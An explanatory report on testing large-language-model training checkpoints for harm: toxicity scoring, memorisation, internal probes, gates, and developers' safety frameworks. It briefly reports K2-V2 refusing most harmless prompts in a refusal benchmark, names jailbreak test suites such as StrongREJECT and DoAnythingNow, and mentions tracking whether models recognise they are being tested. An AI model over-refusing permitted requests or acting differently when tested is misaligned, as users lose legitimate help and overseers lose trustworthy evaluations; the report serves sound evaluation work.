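# Safety tests on training checkpoints: toxicity, memorisation and internal probes beside benchmark tracking

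## Checkpoints and the tests run on them

Training a large language model takes weeks or months, and its developers save copies of it, called checkpoints, along the way. Developers and researchers test these checkpoints while training is still under way, mostly for capability, such as whether the model can do school arithmetic or complete a Python function. A few tests check for harm instead, by measuring whether the model produces abusive text, whether it repeats its training data word for word, and whether its internal representation of harmful content has changed. How far these safety tests can be trusted depends on what a partly trained model is and what testers can measure in it.

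### Tokens, steps and saved copies

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer one, or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a piece of human text. The error on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is 0.69 for a probability of one in two and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The loss is the average of this error over many tokens.

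Training adjusts the model in steps. At each step, the training program runs a batch of text through the model, computes the loss and changes all the weights slightly. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account by the open-source AI company Hugging Face of how it trains its models, describes a small experimental set-up that uses about 1.5 million tokens a step for 20,000 steps, or about 30 billion tokens in all. Full-size runs are much longer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes its data and code along with its models. The smaller Olmo 3 has 7 billion weights, and its main stage of training used 4 million tokens a step and 5.93 trillion tokens in all, or nearly 1.5 million steps.

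A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Developers save checkpoints mainly so that they don't lose the whole run if a machine crashes, but each one is also a working model that a tester can load and run. The interval between checkpoints varies. The first Olmo came with more than 500 intermediate checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, according to *OLMo* (2024). Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, divided the training data for their model Amber into 360 chunks and saved a checkpoint for each, or about one every 3.5 billion tokens.

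Testing a checkpoint takes only the weights, but resuming a run also takes the running averages that the training algorithm keeps of its recent adjustments. The Amber team did not save these averages, so they started afresh each time the run resumed. Liu and colleagues suspect that this caused some of their later trouble.

### The stages of training

Training happens in stages, and a checkpoint means something different in each. In pre-training, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens, most of them from web pages. Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses a smaller, more selective mixture with a lot of mathematics, code and question-answering. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant through several further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns to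 favour the better of two answers, and in reinforcement learning, it receives a reward for answers that pass some check. Olmo 3's pre-training mixture held 5.9 trillion tokens and its mid-training mixture 100 billion, followed by another 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. For the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, training up to that point took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

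Developers use the word "mid-training" differently. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that one developer used it for a phase of multilingual and long-document data, another for a gradual shift in the data mixture, and a third for a phase in which the adjustments to the weights shrink. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pre-training and post-training. This report uses the same broad definition, which includes the long-document phase.

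A base model is a model trained only to predict text, before anyone trains it to follow instructions or refuse requests. In practice the distinction is not sharp. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into mid-training to prepare the model for later training. Hugging Face did much the same with SmolLM3, and added a few hundred thousand samples in chat format during the long-document phase. So a late checkpoint of a base model may well have some of an assistant's habits, even though early checkpoints from the same run will have none.

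### What testers read off a checkpoint

The test that takes the least compute is measuring the loss, or prediction error, on text that the developers kept out of training. A domain loss, or bucket loss, is the loss on one kind of held-out text, such as code or web pages. For example, a tester might set aside ten thousand Python files and compute the loss on them at every checkpoint. Domain losses can reveal changes that are hard to see in the overall loss. Code makes up 6.89% of the Olmo 3 pre-training mixture. If the held-out text had the same proportions, and the loss on code rose by 0.10 while the other losses stayed the same, the overall loss would rise by about 0.007, and hardly anyone would notice. It is more useful to compare a domain's loss with its own earlier values than with the losses of other domains, because some kinds of text are easier to predict. Hugging Face points out that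 training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages because the next token is easier to guess.

A quality slice is a fixed subset of evaluation data whose score is reported separately, because an overall average can hide a change in it. To decide what to train on, Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web text into 480 cells, using 24 topics and 20 tiers of quality. A tester could use the same grid to track the loss on held-out documents from a single cell, such as the lowest tier of pages on politics. The documents must stay the same across checkpoints so that any change in the loss comes from the model and not the data.

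Benchmarks are sets of questions with scored answers, and full benchmarks are slow to run hundreds of times. A microbenchmark is a small, quick benchmark, or a subset of a larger one, that a developer can run on every checkpoint, though *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) uses the word only for subsets. HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations, has about 10,000 questions. Hugging Face ran 1,000 of them in its small experiments, accepting some extra noise in return for speed.

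In a toxicity test, a checkpoint completes a set of prompts, and a classifier or judge model scores the completions. A prompt might be the first half of a sentence from an online argument. The checkpoint generates the next twenty tokens, and the classifier scores how abusive they are from 0 to 1.

A memorisation test checks whether a checkpoint reproduces text from its training data when given the text that precedes it. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 sequences from each chunk of Amber's data, prompted the model with the first 32 tokens of each, and compared the next 32 tokens it generated with the original. A sequence is extractable if the model completes it exactly. Researchers who control the training data can also plant an artificial string, called a canary, and test whether the model has memorised it.

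An internal probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher fits to a model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text) to detect a concept such as harmfulness. The model does not need to write anything for the probe to work. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes a probe for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The researchers ran toxic and non-toxic texts through the model, averaged the last layer's activations over all the tokens of each text, and fitted a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The fitted weights form a direction in activation space, and a text whose activations lie further along it counts as more toxic.

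A probe shift is a change between checkpoints in a probe's direction, its accuracy, or the activations it takes as input. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) measures something close to this during preference optimisation, one stage of post-training. It tracks, neuron by neuron, how far the model's activations move along a probe's direction.

In this literature, "probe" has one meaning in work on model internals and another in security testing. Both of those papers use "toxicity probe" to mean a classifier on activations. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, a security testing tool, lists toxicity generation among the weaknesses it "probes for", and garak's *Vulnerability probes* documentation describes a probe as a component that sends prompts to a model, sometimes thousands of them, to find one kind of weakness. A log entry reading "toxicity probe up at step 40,000" could therefore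 mean that the model has begun to produce more abuse, or that its activations now separate abusive text from harmless text more cleanly, which could happen without any increase in abuse. From here on, *toxicity test* means prompts and scored output, and *internal probe* means a classifier on activations.

### Why test before training ends

Testing checkpoints during training can reveal a fault before a developer has spent the money for the full run. Hugging Face found one this way while training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, on a planned 11 trillion tokens. At around 1 trillion tokens, the loss was still falling and the benchmark scores were still rising, but saved checkpoints of SmolLM2, an older model with 1.7 billion weights, had scored higher at the same point in training. The main untested difference was that SmolLM3 was too big for one processor, so the software split it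 across two. The team trained a 1.7-billion-weight model with the new set-up, once split and once whole, and the split version performed worse. The software had used the same random seed for the starting weights of both halves. The team fixed the bug and restarted training from scratch. The reset and debugging took 46,080 GPU-hours, a sixth of what the main run went on to use.

Although that case did not involve safety, it shows that a model can have a serious fault while its loss curve looks healthy, and that checkpoints from an earlier model can reveal the fault. The team had to restart because the error was in the starting weights and therefore in every checkpoint. When a fault enters later, developers can roll back to the last checkpoint before it and continue training without whatever caused it.

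The data is often the cause. Four of Amber's 360 data chunks made the loss computation break down, and the team skipped them. Other data faults are harder to notice. While fine-tuning SmolLM3, the Hugging Face team got acceptable scores, but people who chatted with the model noticed that it ignored every instruction to adopt a persona. The data-processing code had dropped all the system messages, where such instructions go.

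Tests for harm are probably most useful for catching faults that raise no error. Ettinger and colleagues blocked adult sites, removed documents with sensitive personal information from their collection of academic PDFs, and deleted exact duplicates, which made up 67% of their web documents at that stage. Any of these steps could fail in this way on part of the data. A jump in a checkpoint's toxicity or memorisation score might then be the first sign of the failure, if the score is sensitive enough, which would need to be tested.

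Developers also use tests to choose checkpoints. For the larger Olmo 3 model, they ran mid-training twice in parallel, merged the resulting models, and used evaluations to choose the final checkpoints. People do not always build on the last checkpoint. Liu and colleagues made AmberSafe, their safety-tuned model, from checkpoint 355.

A developer can turn any of these readings into a gate, a rule that stops a run or triggers a review when a checkpoint's score crosses a set limit. For example, the limit might be that the model reproduces no more than 2% of sampled training passages word for word. SmolLM3 was restarted without a gate, after people looked at the curves and judged the progress too slow. With a gate, someone makes that judgement in advance by setting the limit, and setting it well requires knowing what scores are normal at that stage of a run.

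### Why a base model needs different tests

Testers usually check an assistant's safety by sending it harmful requests and counting refusals. That count means very little for a base model, which continues text. If the prompt asks how to make a poison, the model might answer, but it might equally produce another question, as on an exam paper, or the next paragraph of a detective novel. Nobody has taught the model to refuse, so the lack of a refusal is not a defect, and a harmless continuation does not show caution.

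Testers therefore write the prompt as the opening of a document and score what follows, or they skip generation and look at the probabilities the model gives to possible continuations. Capability tests use probabilities too. Early in training, models do badly on questions that list the options as A, B, C and D, so for its short experiments Hugging Face leaves the list out of the prompt and checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. In principle, a tester could compare a toxic ending with a harmless one in the same way.

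Mid-training makes toxicity scores harder to interpret. Once instruction data enters the mixture, a prompt that used to elicit a forum rant may start to elicit an assistant-like reply. The toxicity score would fall, but the model might still produce the rant as readily as before if the prompt looked a little more like a forum post.

### Three questions for any such test

These tests measure harm imperfectly. A toxicity classifier scores wording, which is only part of what makes text harmful, so it can give a high score to a slur quoted in a history essay and a score near zero to polite instructions for defrauding a pensioner. An exact-match memorisation test misses a passage reproduced with one word changed, and it gives a software licence copied on a million pages the same weight as someone's home address. Internal probes can pick up peculiarities of the texts used to fit them. One of the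 toxic directions that *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* extracts from GPT-2 is distinctly gendered, which the paper attributes to the dataset and the model.

A test run on successive checkpoints needs to distinguish real changes from noise. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prompts draw toxic text at one checkpoint and 26 at the next, a rise of nearly a third. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 percentage points. The rise is 0.6 points, so chance alone would often produce it. Training adds further variation because the weights keep changing. Ettinger and colleagues dropped BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, because models kept switching between the more common answer and the less common one. A yes-or-no safety test could have the same problem.

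A checkpoint's toxicity score may not predict how the finished model behaves. Even within pre-training, an early trend can reverse. Amber's score on MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, fell at first and then climbed, so extrapolating from the first checkpoints would have given the wrong direction. Post-training is a bigger change because it is designed to alter the behaviour that a toxicity test measures. Two checkpoints with different toxicity scores might become equally polite assistants, or the difference might survive and appear only under unusual prompts. Finding out which happens requires putting several checkpoints through the same post-training and testing the resulting models.

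## What developers report running during training

A full testing programme for a training run has three layers. The training software records the loss and other signs of trouble at every step. At intervals, the developers test saved checkpoints to see whether the model has gained or lost abilities. Finally, they run a longer set of tests on the finished model, usually with some human judges, and decide whether to release it.

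Toxicity and memorisation tests on checkpoints belong in the middle layer, next to the capability benchmarks. A sensible minimum for a pre-training checkpoint would be:

- the overall loss, and separate losses for general prose, code, mathematics, web pages, books and papers
- part of MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and HumanEval (short Python functions)
- a toxicity test and a check for memorised canaries

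Amber and Olmo 3, two of the best-documented open projects, have published far more on capability than on toxicity or memorisation.

In mid-training, developers usually add tests for whatever they are trying to improve, such as medical or legal knowledge, and keep a general baseline of older tests to catch anything the model forgets. Like held-out text, the baseline has to stay unchanged, with the same questions, prompts and scoring at every checkpoint and in every run. If a team switches to a stricter toxicity classifier halfway through a run, the toxicity score will rise even if the model's writing hasn't changed.

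Developers change their tests, often for good reasons. Ettinger and colleagues replaced the judge model in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat answers, partly because the new judge cost about 90% less. Scores from the two judges are not comparable, so anyone comparing Olmo 3 with an older model has to rerun the older model with the new judge.

### Tests inside the training loop

In an in-loop evaluation, the training program pauses training to test the model in memory. Developers can also load a saved checkpoint on other machines and test it while training continues.

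The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 with the OLMo-core library, whose add-ons are documented in *train.callbacks*. By default, the library saves a permanent checkpoint every 250 steps and runs in-loop evaluations every 1,000 steps. With these settings, the smaller Olmo 3 model would have gone through nearly 1,500 rounds of evaluation, though the team may have used different ones.

The add-ons in the manual can run a list of benchmark tasks, record detailed statistics on the model's activations, and count loss spikes, defined as values more than six standard deviations above the mean of the last 128. None of them tests for toxicity or memorisation. Users can write their own add-ons, so someone may have run such a test, but it would have had to be built first.

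The time these tests take is probably part of the reason. A model can compute the loss on a passage in one pass, but it needs twenty passes to generate twenty tokens, and a toxicity test then needs a second model to score the output. At the speed that Ettinger and colleagues report, 1,000 training steps of the larger Olmo 3 model take a little over an hour on 1,024 GPUs. Pausing all of those GPUs for a five-minute toxicity test every 1,000 steps would make the run about 8% longer. Testing saved checkpoints on a few spare machines avoids the pauses, but the results arrive later.

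None of the add-ons in the OLMo-core manual stops a run because of a bad score. The spike counter only records spikes. The evaluation add-on can cancel a run after the first round of tests, but it does so whatever the scores are, so that people can run the tests without further training. Unless a team has built its own tool, someone has to watch the charts and decide when to stop. That person adds the tag "cancel" to the run in the logging service, and the program shuts it down.

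### Which checkpoints the open projects tested

Amber and Olmo 3 both have enough documentation to match most tests to a stage of training.

| Model | Tests | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amber | Four general benchmarks | All 360 checkpoints |
| Amber | Memorisation | 10 selected checkpoints |
| Olmo 3 | Mathematics, code and question-answering | Pre-training and mid-training |
| Olmo 3 | Six development safety tests | Post-training runs |
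| Olmo 3 | Four held-out safety tests | Models from each post-training stage |

Outsiders can check much of Amber's record. In *Inquiry on Open-Sourcing Model Checkpoints*, a discussion on the model's download page, a team member points to public charts of each checkpoint's scores. Checkpoint 100, for instance, scored 37.2 on OpenBookQA, a science quiz. Anyone can download that checkpoint and try to reproduce the score, and LLM360, the project behind Amber, has published its evaluation code in the Analysis360 repository.

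Liu and colleagues ran four benchmarks on every checkpoint: ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, is the closest of these to a safety test. Amber's score on it seemed to fall as training went on, and they do not explain why.

The team measured memorisation on only 10 checkpoints, as an example of what others could do with the release, and found that more than 1% of the sampled sequences were extractable. They report no toxicity scores. They suggest that, before deploying the model, people could review its risks by inspecting the training data and running bias tests such as BOLD, which measures bias in generated text.

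A saved checkpoint can also differ slightly from the model in training. Amber's early checkpoints stored each weight in 16 bits, although the training program kept 32, and Liu and colleagues think this may have made the model somewhat less accurate. The difference is probably small for most purposes, but a team that fixes such a bug partway through a run could see a small, abrupt change in every score, including the safety scores.

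For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues assembled a suite of 43 tasks to guide base model development. They used an easier version for experiments on small models and the main version for decisions about the final pre-training run and mid-training. The results tables for the base models cover mathematics, code, general knowledge and reading, but no safety tests. The published safety scores begin with post-training.

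### Development tests and held-out tests

Developers who watch the score on a frozen test for months tend to make choices that raise it, whether or not the model gets better at anything else. The usual remedy is to leave some tests out of every decision.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous Olmo models, urges developers to declare which tests they used during development and which they held out. In its own comparison, gains on the development benchmarks mostly carried over to the held-out ones, but all of these were capability tests, so the result may not extend to safety.

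Ettinger and colleagues did the same for Olmo 3, holding back four capability benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, until after the release. A team that tracks MMLU-Pro at every checkpoint, as in the minimum list above, can no longer use it as an independent check. Developers face the same choice with safety tests, but there are fewer good ones, so it is harder to hold any back.

During post-training, the Olmo 3 team tracked six safety tests that they had also used for earlier models. HarmBench, DoAnythingNow, WildGuard-Test, WildJailbreak-Test and TrustLLM-JailbreakTrigger mainly measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, many of which are disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training). The sixth, XSTest, mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, such as questions about how to kill a computer process.

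The four held-out tests cover more varied ground:

- ToxiGen gives the model ten toxic sentences about a demographic group, and a classifier scores what it adds.
- StrongREJECT tries 37 jailbreak techniques on forbidden requests.
- WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system.
- BBQ looks for social stereotypes in the model's answers to multiple-choice questions.

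The held-out tests also provide a check on the scoring. A single classifier, WildGuard, scores all six development tests, so any systematic error it makes will affect all of them. For example, a model could learn a style of answer that WildGuard counts as a refusal but a person would not. Each held-out test has its own scoring method, and none uses WildGuard. The post-training data also overlaps in origin with two of the development tests, since it included about 38,000 prompts from WildGuard's collection and 41,000 from WildJailbreak's. If the development scores rose while the StrongREJECT score fell, the team would have reason to suspect the classifier or the training data.

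Not all of the held-out tests would work on an earlier checkpoint. Every version of Olmo 3 scored between 99.9 and 100 on ToxiGen, so the test could not distinguish between post-training stages. Some other developers' models scored lower, including one at 86.4, so the test can detect a bad model but not a small change in a good one.

Ettinger and colleagues score WMDP by the share of questions the model gets wrong, on the reasoning that a model without dangerous knowledge is safer. Olmo 3's finished models scored between about 33 and 46. A model that guessed at random would score about 75, because each question has four options. An early checkpoint that couldn't follow the instructions at all would score close to 100, because an answer in the wrong format also counts as wrong. Plotting this score over a training run would probably make the model look steadily more dangerous, even though most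 of the change would come from the model learning to answer exam questions.

Refusal tests can mislead in the opposite direction. In the same comparison, the finished version of K2-V2, a 70-billion-weight model from LLM360, refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak-Test but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones. A gate based only on refusals of harmful prompts would have passed it. For this reason, Ettinger and colleagues average the two figures, which gives K2-V2 a score of about 53.

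Testing uses a larger share of compute in post-training than in pre-training, partly because reasoning models write long answers. Supervised fine-tuning of the larger Olmo 3 model took 36 hours, and evaluating, merging and confirming the checkpoints took about 12 more.

Ettinger and colleagues name Marin, from Stanford, and Apertus as other open projects that release material from intermediate stages of training. Outside researchers can therefore fill some of the gaps by running their own toxicity or memorisation tests on those models, regardless of which tests the developers ran.

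### Testing intervals at closed developers

Companies that keep their checkpoints private publish policies more often than test scores. In May 2024, sixteen of them signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul, agreeing to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". Each company can therefore decide when testing during training is appropriate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reproduces the commitments.

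Some companies set specific intervals for testing. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI's first framework said the company would test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as raw computation. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework set the interval at a sixfold rise in compute or three months of fine-tuning.

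Intervals of this kind leave long gaps late in a run, because compute grows roughly in line with the number of tokens. Under the twofold rule, a developer who tested a 6-trillion-token run at 3 trillion tokens would not have to test again until the end. The same would be true after a test at 1 trillion under the sixfold rule. By comparison, Amber's team ran their benchmarks on 180 checkpoints in the second half of training.

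The effort each test takes partly explains the difference. OpenAI planned to fine-tune a copy of the model to bring out its dangerous capabilities, then score it with and without safeguards. That takes far more work than scoring a few thousand completions. A toxicity test could run much more often, but these frameworks were not written with toxicity in mind.

OpenAI's later documents vary in how firmly they commit the company to testing during training. *How we think about safety and alignment* states that OpenAI runs its evaluations throughout training and deployment. The company's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that risk assessment "may take place" at any point in a model's life, including during development. It commits more firmly to a set of evaluations before deployment.

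The looser document is also the one OpenAI uses as its framework under California's frontier AI law and as its public summary under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and chemical agents, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Its examples of severe harm are a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An abusive paragraph or a leaked home address falls far below that. Following such a framework therefore doesn't require toxicity or memorisation tests on checkpoints, and a company that runs both every day would have no reason to mention them there.

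The frameworks are clearer about who makes the decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. If a model reaches the highest capability level, Critical, during development, the company requires safeguards at once, even if it has no plans to release it.

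In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model can move to the next stage. In September 2026, according to The Indian Express, OpenAI also advised developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and to set blocking thresholds, which are gates in the sense used here. This advice covers only reinforcement learning.

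### Whether anyone has stopped a run

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Such a comparison can establish what each company has promised, which matters more as lawmakers build the frameworks into reporting requirements. Someone would need a company's logs to find out whether it tested a particular checkpoint and what it did about the score.

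Open projects publish some of these logs, but even their summaries can be wrong. In a table of what various projects have released, Liu and colleagues list the running averages used to resume training as released for Amber, but the team never saved them. The mistake is probably innocent, and readers can catch it only because the paper is open about what went wrong. Readers of a closed company's policy have nothing comparable to check it against.

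Openness was also becoming less common in 2023. Seven of the fourteen earlier models in the same table came with intermediate checkpoints, but none of the five most recent, which include Llama 2 and Mistral, did.

Published logs usually cover the run that succeeded. If a team abandoned a run after a bad toxicity score and restarted with cleaner data, the release might contain only the second run, whose toxicity scores would look normal throughout. The scores would also look normal if a team tried three toxicity tests and reported only the one with the most sensible curve. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* asks developers to state which tasks they monitor during development, which would help readers detect selective reporting of tests but would not reveal abandoned runs.

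OpenAI provides the clearest public case of a developer holding back training over safety. In August 2026, it reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that it was keeping its largest planned run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment. It attributed the slowdown to a security incident involving Hugging Face and to early signs that an upcoming model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. It did not publish a checkpoint score that had crossed a limit, or say what result would allow the large run to start.

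## Measuring toxicity in text generated by successive checkpoints

A team can test its checkpoints for toxicity with an existing method, which researchers have used in much the same form since 2020. Every step involves choices, and some of them can change the score as much as a real change in the model would.

### From prompts to a score

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts* from a collection of web pages linked to on Reddit. They scored sentences from these pages with Perspective API, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, because a random draw would have contained few toxic ones. The first half of each sentence, about 12 tokens on average, became a prompt. About 22,000 prompts were themselves toxic and 77,000 were not, and testers usually report results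 for the two groups separately.

The model then writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. Gehman and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a setting of 0.9, which means the model picks each token at random from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to 90%. This excludes the least likely tokens.

Perspective API scores the continuations too. By Jigsaw's definition, a toxic comment is rude or unreasonable and would probably drive other people out of the conversation. A continuation counts as toxic if it scores 0.5 or more. Gehman and colleagues summarise the scores in two ways:

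- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all the prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

On the non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48, so nearly half of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation.

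A third measure is the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that count as toxic. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the main toxicity measure in HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford.

The full set of prompts requires 2.5 million continuations per checkpoint, so most testers use a sample. *OPT* (2022), the paper on a family of Meta models, used 10,000 prompts, which still requires 250,000 continuations. In *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023), Wang, Ping and colleagues ran a test this large on only one of their four model sizes. HELM uses 1,000 prompts and five continuations per prompt.

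### How 25 tries change the curve

If each continuation has a 2% chance of being toxic, independently of the others, the chance that all 25 are non-toxic is 0.98^25, or about 60%, so the toxicity probability is about 40%. If the chance per continuation rises to 3%, the toxicity probability becomes 1 − 0.97^25, or about 53%. A chart of toxicity probability would therefore show a one-point rise in the chance per continuation as a rise of nearly 14 points.

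The toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations is toxic. It equals 1 − (1 − p)^25, where p is the chance that any one continuation is toxic, so the effect of a rise in p depends on its starting value. A rise from zero to 1% adds 22 percentage points, but a rise from 10% to 11% adds less than 2, because about 93% of prompts already produce at least one toxic continuation. If a model's output grew steadily more toxic during training, the curve would climb steeply and then flatten, and a reader might wrongly conclude that toxicity had stopped rising.

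An experiment by Gehman and colleagues shows this flattening. They pre-trained GPT-2 further, once on non-toxic web documents and once on toxic ones, and measured its toxicity probability each time.

| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| After non-toxic documents | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| After toxic documents | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

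Training on toxic documents added 29 points on the non-toxic prompts and 8 on the toxic ones. But if all prompts in a group were equally likely to produce a toxic continuation, these figures would mean that the share of toxic continuations rose from 2.6% to 5.7% for non-toxic prompts and from 8.1% to 12.1% for toxic prompts, a larger increase in percentage points.

The experiment is also some evidence that the test responds to training data, which it must do to catch a broken filter. However, the experiment used documents selected for toxicity. A filter that failed on 1% of the data would have a much smaller effect, which the test might not detect.

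The toxicity probability also depends on how risk is spread across prompts, which is uneven in real use. If 2% of prompts always led to toxic text and the others never did, the toxic fraction and the toxicity probability would both be 2%. If the same amount of toxic text were spread evenly over all the prompts, the toxicity probability would be 40%. A team should therefore plot the toxic fraction next to the toxicity probability, to see whether the model is producing more toxic text or the same amount in response to more prompts. Comparisons also require the same number of continuations per prompt. With HELM's five, a 2% chance per continuation gives a toxicity probability of about 10%.

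### Implicit toxicity and tests without sampling

Perspective API often misses hostility that readers need background knowledge to recognise. ToxiGen is a set of more than 270,000 machine-written statements, both toxic and harmless, about 13 minority groups. It includes implicit toxicity, such as a polite sentence suggesting that a group is naturally dishonest.

The Olmo 3 team prompted its models with toxic sentences. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025), an account of an Indian language model, describes a ToxiGen test that uses both toxic and neutral prompts, sometimes with examples for the model to follow. A classifier trained to detect subtle hate speech then labels the output, and the result is the share labelled toxic.

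ToxiGen probably suits pre-training checkpoints better than finished assistants. It had no room to show a difference for Olmo 3's post-trained models, but base models leave more room. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's earlier base model with 65 billion weights produced toxic text in about 22% of cases. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 9% for AmberChat, a chat model made from Amber. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the prompts may have differed.

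Other projects use the same dataset, ToxiGen, to test whether a model can recognise toxic statements. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), recognition improved steadily as the researchers added more toxic text to the pre-training data. A rising ToxiGen score on a chart could therefore mean either that a model writes more toxic text or that it has become better at recognising it.

A likelihood-based test avoids generating text. The tester writes two endings for each prompt, one toxic and one harmless, and computes the probability the checkpoint gives each. If the toxic ending is 20 times less likely than the harmless one at one checkpoint and 10 times less likely at the next, the toxic ending has become relatively more likely, even if neither ending would appear among 25 samples. *LLaMA* (2023) reports results from CrowS-Pairs, a test of this type for stereotypes that compares the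 probabilities of paired sentences.

The test needs only one pass per ending and no classifier, and its result has no sampling noise. The ratio is more informative than the probability of the toxic ending alone, which tends to rise during training because the model is learning English. But the test covers only the endings someone thought to write, and a model could avoid all of them and still be abusive. A team could run the test on every checkpoint and generate text from every tenth.

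### The shortage of published curves

Few researchers seem to have published curves showing how the toxicity of generated text changes across pre-training checkpoints, although suitable checkpoints have been public for years. Pythia, a project from the non-profit EleutherAI, offers 154 checkpoints for each of its model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. BLOOM, a large multilingual model from 2022, also came with intermediate checkpoints. The Amber team tested all 360 of its checkpoints but did not measure toxicity.

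Some studies come close to measuring toxicity in text from successive checkpoints. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that answers to ten questions about bias changed back and forth across 120 checkpoints of K2, a 65-billion-weight model. Ten questions are too few to establish a trend. Qian and colleagues used ToxiGen to fit internal probes on all of Amber's checkpoints, but the text they scored for toxicity came from AmberChat. *Apertus* (2025) tracks the performance of Apertus, an open multilingual model, from pre-training onwards, but its safety scores describe the post-trained models. Those scores come from Llama Guard 3, so they can't be compared with results from Perspective API.

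*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) mainly presents a statistical test for such shifts, but it also measures toxicity during fine-tuning. It compares aligned versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral with ten checkpoints of each that fine-tuning had corrupted. Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts generally rose in the later checkpoints, though not for Mistral. Gemma started with the lowest score and became the most toxic of the three, so a low starting score did not guarantee low toxicity later.

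Comparisons between model sizes give weaker evidence of how toxicity changes during training. *LLaMA* found that toxicity increased with size, and *Llama 2* reports an increase in its pre-trained models with 13 and 70 billion weights. If more capable models write more toxic text, toxicity may also rise as a single model improves during training. This inference is unreliable without toxicity measurements from successive checkpoints of an actual run, because larger and smaller models differ in more than capability.

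The computing time required doesn't fully explain the shortage of these measurements. Generating 250,000 continuations of 20 tokens at each of Amber's 360 checkpoints would produce 1.8 billion tokens, while the training run used 1.26 trillion. Generation uses hardware less efficiently than training, but even if each token took ten times as long, generating all the continuations would take less than 2% of the run's computing time.

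### When the classifier is wrong

Toxicity classifiers react strongly to particular words. Early versions of Perspective API gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" because they named an identity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, describes similar errors with African-American English and with slurs that a group has reclaimed. The errors also vary by language. One Hindi insult scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97.

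A constant bias in the toxicity scores should mostly cancel out when a tester compares two checkpoints of the same model, but only if both generate text about the same subjects in the same kind of language. New training data can change the subjects or the language. If a developer adds forum posts in African-American English, the score may rise although the text is no more hostile than before, and if some continuations switch into Hindi, it may fall. To check for this, a tester could separately score the continuations that mention an identity group and those in each language, then see whether the change is confined to one of these subsets.

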